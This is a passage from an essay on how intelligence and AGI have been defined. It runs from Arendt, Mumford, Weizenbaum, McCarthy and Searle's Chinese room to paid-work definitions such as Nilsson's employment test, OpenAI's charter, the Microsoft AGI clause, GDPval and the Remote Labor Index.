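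Arendt divides the mind in a similar way. Thought has no aim outside itself and produces no results. Cognition has a definite aim and ends when it reaches it. It can also fail, as a carpenter fails when he makes a two-legged table. Logical reasoning, such as drawing a conclusion from premises, is a "brain power" that she compares to the strength of a labourer's body. She says this power is what we usually mean by intelligence, and that intelligence tests measure it much as other devices measure physical strength.

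Her argument about computers follows from this. If human beings were simply animals with superior brain power, the new electronic machines, which had even more, would be little artificial humans. Arendt thinks they plainly aren't. They are labour-saving devices that add fast enough to replace multiplication with repeated addition. She concludes that "reckoning with consequences", which Hobbes had equated with reason, is not the highest human capacity.

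The computers of 1958 don't support such a broad conclusion. They beat people at arithmetic, which shows at most that arithmetic isn't our highest capacity. No machine could then reckon with the consequences of cutting a tax or ending a marriage. Machines have since become much better at this, which supports the premise about brain power but makes it harder to take for granted that a machine is nothing like a person. Arendt could answer that every new ability is only more brain power, but then nothing a machine does could ever be evidence against her view.

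Arendt could accept the goal-based definition of intelligence and still say that intelligence matters less than its admirers think. Her deeper complaint is about usefulness. A chair is useful for sitting at a desk, the desk for writing invoices, the invoices for getting paid, and so on. She repeats a question from the eighteenth-century writer Gotthold Lessing, "What is the use of use?" Naming another use would only make the chain longer, so people who think only as makers can't say what the whole chain is for.

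In the prologue, Arendt worries that people may become unable to think about what they can do, and would then need machines to think and speak for them. Her best-known example of skill without thought came five years later, in her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She portrayed him as an efficient official who never thought about what he was doing. The historian Bettina Stangneth later studied what he wrote and said while hiding in Argentina, and found a committed Nazi who had thought a good deal about what he did. Eichmann was probably a bad example, although plenty of people do skilled work without asking what it is for.

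### Mumford on what the ground preserves

Mumford objected on historical grounds, arguing in the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) that early humans look like toolmakers mainly because stone tools survive in the ground, while dances, dreams and conversations don't.

He added that the early tools weren't very impressive compared with a bird's nest or a beaver's dam. In his view, human technology became distinctive only when people combined it with language, art and knowledge that they passed on. He thought the human brain had far more energy than survival required, and that people were troubled by their dreams. In his account, they calmed themselves with rituals, repeating the same movements together, and language grew out of these shared patterns. He believed people developed their own minds in this way before they made much else.

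Archaeologists have since confirmed that the record is misleading. In the 1990s, excavators at Schöningen in Germany found wooden spears at least 200,000 years old. In 2023, Larry Barham and colleagues described two interlocking logs from Kalambo Falls in Zambia, which someone had notched to fit together about 476,000 years ago. The logs lasted only because the ground was waterlogged. These finds only partly support Mumford, because spears and joinery are also technology. The part of the record that rotted away evidently included many tools, as well as whatever rituals went with them.

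His claim about what came first is much weaker. If rituals leave no trace, their absence from the record fits equally well with their coming first, last or not at all. The oldest stone tools that archaeologists generally accept are about 2.6 million years old or slightly older, and some flakes from Lomekwi in Kenya may be 3.3 million years old. The oldest candidates for symbols are far younger. Somebody scratched a zigzag on a shell in Java roughly half a million years ago, though nobody knows why, and people at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved patterns on ochre between about 100,000 and 75,000 years ago. It is possible, but a lot to assume, that people performed ritual dances throughout the two million years between the first tools and the first of these markings.

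Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey, is better evidence for Mumford. Around 9500 BC, before farming, people put up huge carved pillars there. Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavation, thought they had gathered for rituals first and that settled life came later. Excavators have since found houses and many grinding stones at the site, so people may well have lived there all along. In any case, the site is far too recent to settle how the human mind began.

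Tool-making and language may also have developed together. In 2015 Thomas Morgan and colleagues had 184 people learn to strike sharp flakes from stone and pass the skill along. The learners did better when someone taught them, especially in words, but watching an expert helped little more than studying the finished flakes. Ancestors who depended on such flakes would have benefited from being able to explain how to make them. However, the volunteers had spoken all their lives, unlike the first toolmakers.

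Mumford's argument weakens the tool-making definition most as an account of where human intelligence came from. The goal-based definition can accommodate his point, since calming a frightened group or persuading a rival is also a goal.

### Weizenbaum's frame of reference

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, knew from his own work how little a program needs to seem intelligent. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. If someone wrote that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes how his secretary started using it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was appalled that some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients.

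In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argues that "intelligence" is meaningless without a specified frame of reference, the domain of thought and action in which to judge it. He says that an American judge, however intelligent and fair, could not sit in a Japanese family court, because the judge's intelligence would be alien to the problems there. He sees an even larger gap between people and computers, which don't grow up as children or have a human body. Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, quotes the principle behind this, that "an organism is defined, in large part, by the problems it faces".

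In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats a sentence from his book saying that he sees no way to limit how intelligent a computer could become. He thinks only that it would have learned about the world differently from people, and would therefore remain alien in some human affairs.

If he is right, Legg and Hutter's sum over every environment adds up things that don't belong on one scale. Hibbard's "no free lunch" result partly supports him, since an agent's rank depends on which environments get more weight. But a frame of reference can be wide enough to include a great many human problems, as "running a hospital" does, and a machine might do well in that frame without having been a child.

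McCarthy rejected the argument about upbringing. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind still develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that an unusual and much narrower stream of experience can be enough, but it doesn't show that a computer could do the same, since deaf-blind people have human bodies and usually human families. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) added that a program might learn about people by scientific experiment and come to know more about us than we do, just as we know more about dogs than dogs know about themselves. This is a better reply, because a vet doesn't need a dog's experience to treat dogs.

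### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum also distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding means calculating which option best serves aims that somebody has supplied. Choosing comes from judgment and can include settling the aims. For example, doctors have to choose whether age should count when two patients need the same liver. Once they have told a computer how to weigh age, time on the waiting list and the chance of survival, it can decide which patient should get the liver.

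Weizenbaum does not rule out the possibility that a doctor's brain makes choices by a calculation too complicated for the doctor to notice. His argument about who should decide is stronger than his argument about what can be computed. He grants that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might get some of them right, but says they would do so on grounds that no human being should accept. He concludes that, since nobody knows how to make a computer wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

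Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, sets out the book's main argument in three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any part of human experience that language can't describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

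The first step is not obviously true. Buchanan points out that we sometimes want to be anonymous, as when we vote, and nobody thinks a ballot counter should know us as whole persons. The conclusion also needs the premise that a computer without full understanding treats people as less than whole. But a bus timetable has no understanding of its passengers, and using one does not wrong them. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest where understanding is part of the service, as in psychotherapy, and weakest where people only want a correct answer.

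Buchanan had helped develop MYCIN, the program that diagnosed blood infections, and he was more interested in how people use such programs. He took from Weizenbaum the idea that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is willing to override them. On this view, a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This is sensible advice, but it gets harder to follow as programs get better, because a manager who overrides a program that is nearly always right will mostly be making mistakes.

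### Can a machine cure a patient?

Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued about psychotherapy. McCarthy couldn't see what would be wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what the patient lost. He allowed that surgeons need some distance from a patient while operating, but he feared that therapy by computer would teach patients to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy doesn't cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality.

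McCarthy's wording is better because it counts the damage as part of the result, but anyone testing a therapy then has to know which kinds of damage to look for. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell considerably more in the chatbot group than in the group on a waiting list, which is evidence for McCarthy. A questionnaire about symptoms wouldn't detect the change in self-image that Weizenbaum feared, although a researcher could design a questionnaire that did.

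McCarthy didn't support any particular program, and he thought work on computer therapists was premature until people understood the mind better. He mainly objected to Weizenbaum calling such work obscene in principle.

### Horkheimer and instrumental reason

The last chapter of Weizenbaum's book is called "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". Instrumental reason is reasoning about how to achieve given ends without asking whether they are worth having. Weizenbaum took the idea largely from the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, whose *Eclipse of Reason* appeared in 1947.

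Horkheimer says philosophers once expected people to use reason to choose their aims as well as the means to achieve them. He calls this "objective reason". He thinks it has been replaced by "subjective reason", which is only about finding the means to given ends. Someone who accepts only subjective reason can still prefer justice to oppression, but can't call the preference rational. Horkheimer complains that claims about the value of justice had come to sound as meaningless as saying red is more beautiful than blue.

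Weizenbaum argued that because a computer needs an exact problem, people who think in terms of computers tend to turn moral questions into technical ones. The essay *Wisdom and Machines* quotes his complaint that the computer metaphor had turned every problem into a technical one. University of St Andrews lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarise one of his examples, from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but didn't feel that moral opposition was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

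McCarthy thought Weizenbaum was wrong to blame rationality. When the Defense Department puts false assumptions into a computer and gets bad answers, he wrote, we should criticise the assumptions. This argument covers mistakes of fact but not the landmines, because a mine can work exactly as its designers calculated and still blow a farmer's leg off. Even with better data, the scientists would still have had to judge whether such injuries were acceptable in exchange for less bombing.

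Horkheimer doesn't tell them either. He shows what people lose if reason can't judge ends, but that isn't evidence that it can. David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that reason serves the passions and can't set ends by itself, and many philosophers still agree with him. Even these philosophers can criticise a person's aims up to a point. Someone may want two things they can't have together, or may stop wanting something after finding out what it is like. Criticising aims in this way requires reflection, but under a definition that scores only the result, reflection counts only if it improves the result.

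### McCarthy's review

McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book. In an early draft (McCarthy, 1976), he described Weizenbaum as using computers to illustrate a belief held by Mumford and two other critics of technology, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. In the finished version, he called the book "moralistic and incoherent". He objected that it condemned certain experiments and even hypotheses as "obscene" without arguing that they were dangerous or wouldn't work. He feared that officials would use such a vague standard to stop research they disliked.

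Weizenbaum replied that he had nothing against science as such. He argued that no single way of seeing the world, whether scientific, religious or political, is sufficient. He challenged McCarthy's claim that science is the main source of knowledge by asking how McCarthy knew who his father was. McCarthy conceded the mistake and revised his claim to "the main reliable source of *general* knowledge", but admitted that he wasn't satisfied with that version.

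McCarthy's best complaint is that Weizenbaum's criteria are vague. He asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not doing something obscene. Weizenbaum had condemned projects that would replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and thought researchers should also give up projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Buchanan pointed out that the second rule would stop almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport. Weizenbaum said he wasn't asking others to adopt his criteria, only to listen to their own inner voice. But this appeal to conscience has the same defect as Bergson's intuition. As Buchanan says, we don't know what another person's conscience will tell them, so it isn't very reassuring to hear that they have consulted it.

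Weizenbaum made one checkable prediction, that governments and other large organisations would use speech recognition to listen in on people. This was part of the reason he opposed research on it. Intelligence agencies did later use it that way. Speech recognition also provides live captions for deaf people, a benefit he would have had to take into account.

Daniel Greenberger, a physicist, complained that choosing McCarthy to review the book was like letting the wolf tend the sheep. He also made a serious criticism of McCarthy's side, which was that researchers begin by denying that people have any qualities a computer can't model. When someone objects that their models leave out important qualities, he said, they answer that no such qualities exist, so no evidence can count against their view. Arendt's position has the opposite problem, because she could dismiss anything a machine does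 as brain power. Neither accusation fits Weizenbaum and McCarthy very well, since Weizenbaum put no limit on machine intelligence and McCarthy said in 1986 that his confidence about computers understanding human affairs was "just an opinion".

### Searle's Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle asked whether a computer could understand anything just by running the right program, rather than which jobs computers should do. He was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written, which could answer questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man in a restaurant got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he probably hadn't eaten it, although this wasn't in the story.

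Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English that identifies the symbols only by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batches a story about hamburgers and some questions, and call what he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

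Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing he doesn't have in the room. He later argued more formally that running a program is not enough for having a mind, because programs work on the shapes of symbols, minds have meanings, and shapes are not enough to produce meanings.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper he works on, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English though none of their brain cells does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

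This answer relies on the man's own report, which may not be good evidence. He will say no if someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, but the rules will produce a fluent yes if someone asks in Chinese. Searle trusts the no because he assumes that there is nobody to give the yes, but the systems reply denies that assumption. He also considers that there might be two subsystems in one head, and says that only the English one knows what hamburgers are, which again assumes the conclusion.

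The picture of a man with a rulebook also makes the task look much smaller than it is. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is often just part of a word. At one operation a second, the man would take about 6,300 years. This is a reason not to rely much on our sense of what such a room would be like, though it doesn't prove that anything in the room understands.

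The robot reply accepts that symbols by themselves aren't enough, and proposes to connect them to the world by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can see a hamburger and pick one up. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could process them and send out others that moved the arms, without knowing where the first came from or what the second did. But a defender of the robot reply can claim that the whole robot would understand, even if the man inside wouldn't, because the robot's symbols stand in the right relation to hamburgers. Searle therefore has to defeat the systems reply first.

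Searle considers a combination of the replies, in which a robot's behaviour matches a human being's in every way. He grants that it would be rational to attribute a mind to the robot if we knew nothing more about it, but he would stop doing so on learning that it ran a formal program. So even Searle accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind, though not as conclusive evidence.

Searle's argument rests on the claim that simulating a thing doesn't usually produce it. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything, but a simulation of adding two numbers does add them. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like the fire or the addition, and the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't settle that.

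### Three charges against the work definition

Critics often treat three charges against the work definition as one: it leaves out the choice of goals, it leaves out understanding, and it ranks human lives wrongly. We can see that these charges are distinct if we imagine a machine that does every job, from laying bricks to hearing appeals, at least as well as the people who do it now.

Such a machine would refute the claim that computers cannot choose ends, because some jobs require choosing them. A finance minister, for example, has to decide whether the country should care more about hospitals or about debt. The question of who *ought* to choose would remain. If the machine predicted every citizen's vote perfectly and installed the winner without an election, the country would get the same government, but its citizens would not have chosen it. This part of Weizenbaum's argument survives,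 but it concerns authority. It counts against the view that intelligence gives someone the right to rule, and a person can define intelligence by goals without holding that view.

Whether the charge about understanding holds depends on what "understanding" means. In the sense that psychologists tested with trap tubes, a creature understands a tool if it can cope when the problem changes. A machine that did every job would have to cope with burst pipes, lying witnesses and unfamiliar forms, so it would understand a great deal in this sense. Researchers who test current models mostly look for this kind of understanding. Searle's charge would still apply to such a machine, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. An employer could ignore his charge for the same reason, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the machine meant what it said or had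 subjective experience.

The third charge is that the definition treats people as better or worse according to the work they can do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, explain that this is easy to do by accident because intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They also repeat the objection that defining general intelligence by economically valuable work assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. For example, the definition would count a hired cook's work but not the same cooking done by a parent at home.

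A definition of intelligence ranks lives only if someone adds that intelligence, or paid work, is what gives a life its value. A machine that did every job would make that premise very hard to defend, because the premise would then imply that nobody's life was worth much any more. The charge would still apply to anyone who judged people that way, and it would then concern everyone, not only those who were already out of work.

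In 1958, Arendt feared that automation would create a society of labourers without labour, who had forgotten the higher activities that would make their freedom worth having. That seems too gloomy, since most people who retire find something to do, and much of it, such as running a choir or arguing at a town meeting, is close to what she meant by action.

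## Paid work as the measure of intelligence, since 2005

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, considered a machine that could do people's jobs a practical goal. In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his measure of progress, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do "acceptably".

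Nilsson's sample jobs include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Turing's game used typed answers so that physical abilities would not count, but some of Nilsson's jobs require them, since a roofer's helper has to carry tiles up a ladder.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) compares Nilsson's employment test with two others. In the coffee test, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot college student test, it must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI considers the employment test the most demanding of the three. Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as an example of skill with tools, and as a small part of the employment test, because many jobs involve working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

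The employment test has two advantages over Turing's. It gives a fraction instead of a pass or a fail, and a machine doesn't have to imitate anyone. But the fraction can rise without any machine becoming more versatile. Ticket machines, car washes and payroll programs have each taken over some paid work. Ten thousand such devices, one for every job, would score 100 percent.

Nilsson saw this, and argued against getting there with special-purpose systems. He wanted a general system that starts with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities and can be taught any of thousands of jobs, much as a carpenter teaches an apprentice. This is good advice, but it isn't part of the score. To enforce it, an examiner would have to check how a machine gained the ability to do a job, as well as whether it can do it.

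### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI adopted the best-known version of the paid-work definition in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This is stricter than Nilsson's test in some ways, because the systems have to do better than people, not just acceptably, and largely by themselves. It is looser in that "most" is enough. It also doesn't specify which humans the systems have to beat. A program could fill in tax returns better than the average adult but worse than every accountant, and a business that needs an accountant would compare it with accountants.

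In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise depends on the definition of AGI, because keeping it would require someone to estimate the odds of meeting that definition, and nobody has made its terms precise.

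People soon began to treat the definition as being about cleverness. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the charter and then told readers that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". But a system could easily be smarter than people without being able to do their jobs. It might beat nearly everyone at puzzles, for example, but forget what a customer asked for a few days earlier.

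OpenAI now puts less weight on both descriptions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company has shifted its attention from a future AGI to the present and to who will hold power.

### Suleyman's million dollars

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to study the market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate and sell. Suleyman allowed people to approve some steps and sign the contracts. He called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and saw it as a stage on the way to AGI.

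Giving every contestant the same starting money answers the objection about Bill Gates's gift, but a contestant could still pass by luck. At fair odds, a gambler who stakes $100,000 on a single bet that returns ten times the stake will end up with $1 million one time in ten. If a company tried thirty copies of a system that only made this bet, it should expect about three to pass. Suleyman's contestants have to run a shop, but a shop can also succeed by luck, so a tester should want to see the result repeated.

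Profit also depends on what everyone else is doing, and repetition won't correct for that. The first agent to find a cheap supplier of garden lamps might do very well. If a million identical agents find the same supplier, the price of garden lamps will fall until hardly any of the agents makes money, even though none of them has become less capable.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Starting in 2019, Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to the technology OpenAI built before it achieved AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The later the board declared AGI, the more technology Microsoft would have rights to, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

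In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold the year before. AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors could receive. Lawyers would understandably prefer this to the charter, because accountants can check a profit forecast but not "most economically valuable work". But it is an absurd definition of intelligence, because profit also depends on other things. Saudi Aramco earned about $121 billion in profit in 2023 by selling oil, and a brilliant AI system would fail the test if competitors offered equally brilliant ones at cost.

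Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would go on sharing revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

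Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should look at who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who can change it. A company's definition is suspect as a public standard if the company profits from it, like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates, though the profit doesn't make the definition false. Having a panel of independent experts certify the result was a real improvement, but the announcement didn't say what they would test, and they can't do much with a criterion that two companies with a stake in the result have settled in private.

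Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the history of the AGI clause, quotes a joint statement from 27 February 2026 in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it met were unchanged. Two months later they rewrote the agreement again. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI will make capped payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies therefore removed the AGI condition from the payments without ever declaring it met.

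### GDPval

*GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how much paid work AI can do. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly at a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, engineers, film editors and registered nurses.

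People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task came with instructions and any files it required, and an expert needed about seven hours on average to complete one. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the model's was better, as good or worse.

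A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Two equally good professionals who never tied would each score 50%. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A score of 83% does not mean that the model can do 83% of jobs, or even 83% of any one job. Each task comes with complete instructions and the right files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants and who has the figures. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. For nurses, the test covers only the part of their work that ends in a document. A count of wins also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures for the researchers rated roughly 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. An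 employer might reasonably prefer a worker who is consistently slightly worse to one who is usually better but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used complete freelance projects instead, in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs, video games and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours, and a few took over 100. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered.

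An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The Index is the percentage of projects that meet this standard. It excludes physical work, projects that need a team or conversations with the client, and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

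In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were crude. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open, or a few seconds of video when the client had asked for several minutes, and one house looked different from one drawing to the next. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a new best score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

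Around the time Manus scored 2.5% on the Index, Claude Opus 4.1 scored nearly 48% on GDPval. Both tests use real paid work and compare the AI's output with a professional's. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of work, since an AI that writes good reports may be unable to produce a usable 3D model. A figure for how much paid work AI can do is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the jobs tested.

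Neither test covers most of the economy. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. Both shares are below half, so a machine that did all of these jobs perfectly wouldn't satisfy the charter unless it also did some work that can't be done from home, such as cleaning hotel rooms.

### How much is "most"?

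Suppose an economy has 100 paid workers. Sixty are clerks who earn $30,000 a year each, and forty are specialists who earn $90,000. Another fifty people look after relatives for no pay, and everyone works the same number of hours. A machine can do everything the clerks do but can't replace the specialists or the carers.

| What counts | The machine's share | Is it "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid jobs | 60 of 100, or 60% | Yes |
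| Wages | $1.8 million of $5.4 million, or 33% | No |
| Hours, paid and unpaid | 60 of 150, or 40% | No |

All three figures describe the same machine. Nilsson's fraction of jobs gives 60%, although that depends on whether a million receptionists count as one job or a million. The charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting by value, which would give 33% if wages are a fair measure of value. Someone could choose the first row to announce AGI or the second to deny it without getting a fact wrong.

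The Remote Labor Index has the same ambiguity on a small scale. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average. By the researchers' count, Manus would have earned $1,720, or about 1.2% of the roughly $144,000 that clients had paid for all 240 projects.

The choice between tasks and jobs also matters. Aguilera Briones cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that all labour could be automated only by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so the 69-year gap is very odd, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made of those tasks. The dates are now out of date, but the gap shows how much an answer can depend on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations.

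### Prices

One objection to weighting by wages is that prices reflect what buyers can afford as well as what they need. By that measure, a machine that helps wealthy families avoid tax does more valuable work than one that teaches poor children to read. A defender can answer that any other weights would also reflect somebody's values, and that wages at least come from millions of decisions instead of one committee's. That is a good reason to use wages as one of several measures, but not to treat them as the neutral one.

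Unpaid work is easier to count than critics sometimes suggest. Statisticians often value it at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. In the example, valuing the fifty carers' work at $30,000 each adds $1.5 million to the economy and lowers the machine's share of the total value from 33% to 26%. This method requires an assumption about what care is worth, but so does leaving the carers out, which values their work at zero.

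A more awkward problem is that wages change once the machine is in use. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, concludes that if computers could do all economically valuable work, wages would move towards the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does. Suppose that competition from the machine pushes the clerks' pay down from $30,000 to $10,000, while the specialists still earn $90,000. The clerks' wages now come to $0.6 million out of $4.2 million, so the machine's score falls from 33% to 14%, even though it can do exactly what it did before.

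One could avoid this by using wages from before the machine existed, but then the definition would depend on figures that become less relevant each year.

### When the jobs change

Two centuries ago about 80% of workers were in agriculture, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* in Issues in Science and Technology, and now only a few percent are. If someone in the 1820s had defined a thinking machine as one that could take over most people's jobs, tractors and harvesters would have come very close to qualifying. The charter's word "autonomous" excludes them, since a harvester traditionally needs a driver. It wouldn't necessarily exclude a driverless harvester if most people still worked on farms.

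Updating the list of jobs creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose the sixty clerks lose their jobs and all find new ones that the machine can't do. A measure that counts only the jobs people now hold would put the machine's share at zero, down from 60%. As machines take over more work, the jobs left to people will increasingly be ones that machines do badly, so machines could keep falling short of "most" jobs however capable they become.

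The best reply draws on Nilsson's teachable systems. A harvester can't do the office job that a displaced farm worker moves to, but a general system might learn that job at least as quickly as the worker does. If so, people would have no new jobs to move to, and it would matter much less which year's list of jobs one used. This reply makes the definition more stable by adding a requirement that isn't in the charter, that the machine be able to learn. Without that requirement, the definition can't distinguish general intelligence from the results of two hundred years of good engineering.

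Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, points out in a contribution for the OECD that new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did. Tests of human-level ability may therefore be irrelevant to how useful a machine will be. Email, for example, replaced many letters without automating the work of delivering them. In 1990, a test of mail-carrying robots would not have helped a postal worker predict whether her job was safe.

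### Being able to do a job and actually doing it

Nilsson and OpenAI define their goals by what machines can do, but much of the interest in those goals comes from how employers will respond. In February 2026 Suleyman predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants and other office workers do. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, published in Faster, Please!, complained that he should have had to explain whether he meant that AI would be capable of doing these tasks or that many businesses would actually be using it to do them.

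Whether a machine replaces people at a job depends on law and cost as well as on how well it does the work. A machine may do a notary's job perfectly and still not replace notaries in a country where the law requires a human signature. Companies replaced plenty of receptionists with recorded menus that were much worse at the job, because the menus were cheap. Knowing whether people have lost work to a machine therefore isn't enough to show whether it matches them.

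AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that declaring AGI would have no immediate consequences. Unlike the atomic bomb, which made an obvious difference as soon as it worked, a general-purpose AI needs many other innovations before businesses can make good use of it, and these spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. The essay concludes that we could tell only in retrospect whether a particular system had transformed the economy, so if the definition of AGI includes economic effects, we can't know on the day a system is released whether it qualifies.

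This is a strong argument against mixing capability and adoption in one definition, but it is less convincing as a claim that capability thresholds don't matter. Someone deciding whether to train as an accountant would want to know that a system can do an accountant's work, even if firms take ten years to adopt it. It makes sense to report capability and adoption separately, using blind comparisons such as GDPval for capability and payroll records for adoption.

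The main defence of the paid-work definition is that people need to know which work machines will take over, whatever they think intelligence is. Governments have to plan schools, taxes and pensions, and a receptionist who loses her job to a machine is no better off if the machine doesn't understand the callers. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, by 4 gravitons, makes a version of this case in reply to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, because scientists now study separate abilities instead. 4 gravitons largely accepts this as science but thinks AGI makes sense as a kind of product. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, yet everyone knows what one is, and it changed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did. AGI would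 likewise be a machine that can do enough of the tasks now done by human intelligence that people stop hiring other people for them.

That is a good defence of the measurement, but it does little to show that the measurement is of intelligence. Accepting it also means giving up the claim that there is one general ability to find. One could then talk about labour substitution instead, which would be less exciting but would lose nothing of substance.

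### Workers who are worth more together

Nilsson's test, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all compare a machine with one person doing a job. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, a DeepMind Institute essay from October 2026, Imas, Koh and Legg argue that this leaves out coordination, the ability to work well with others. Legg is the Shane Legg of the universal intelligence formula, and the three still treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. But they think AGI's economic effects depend on how firms combine the abilities of many workers.

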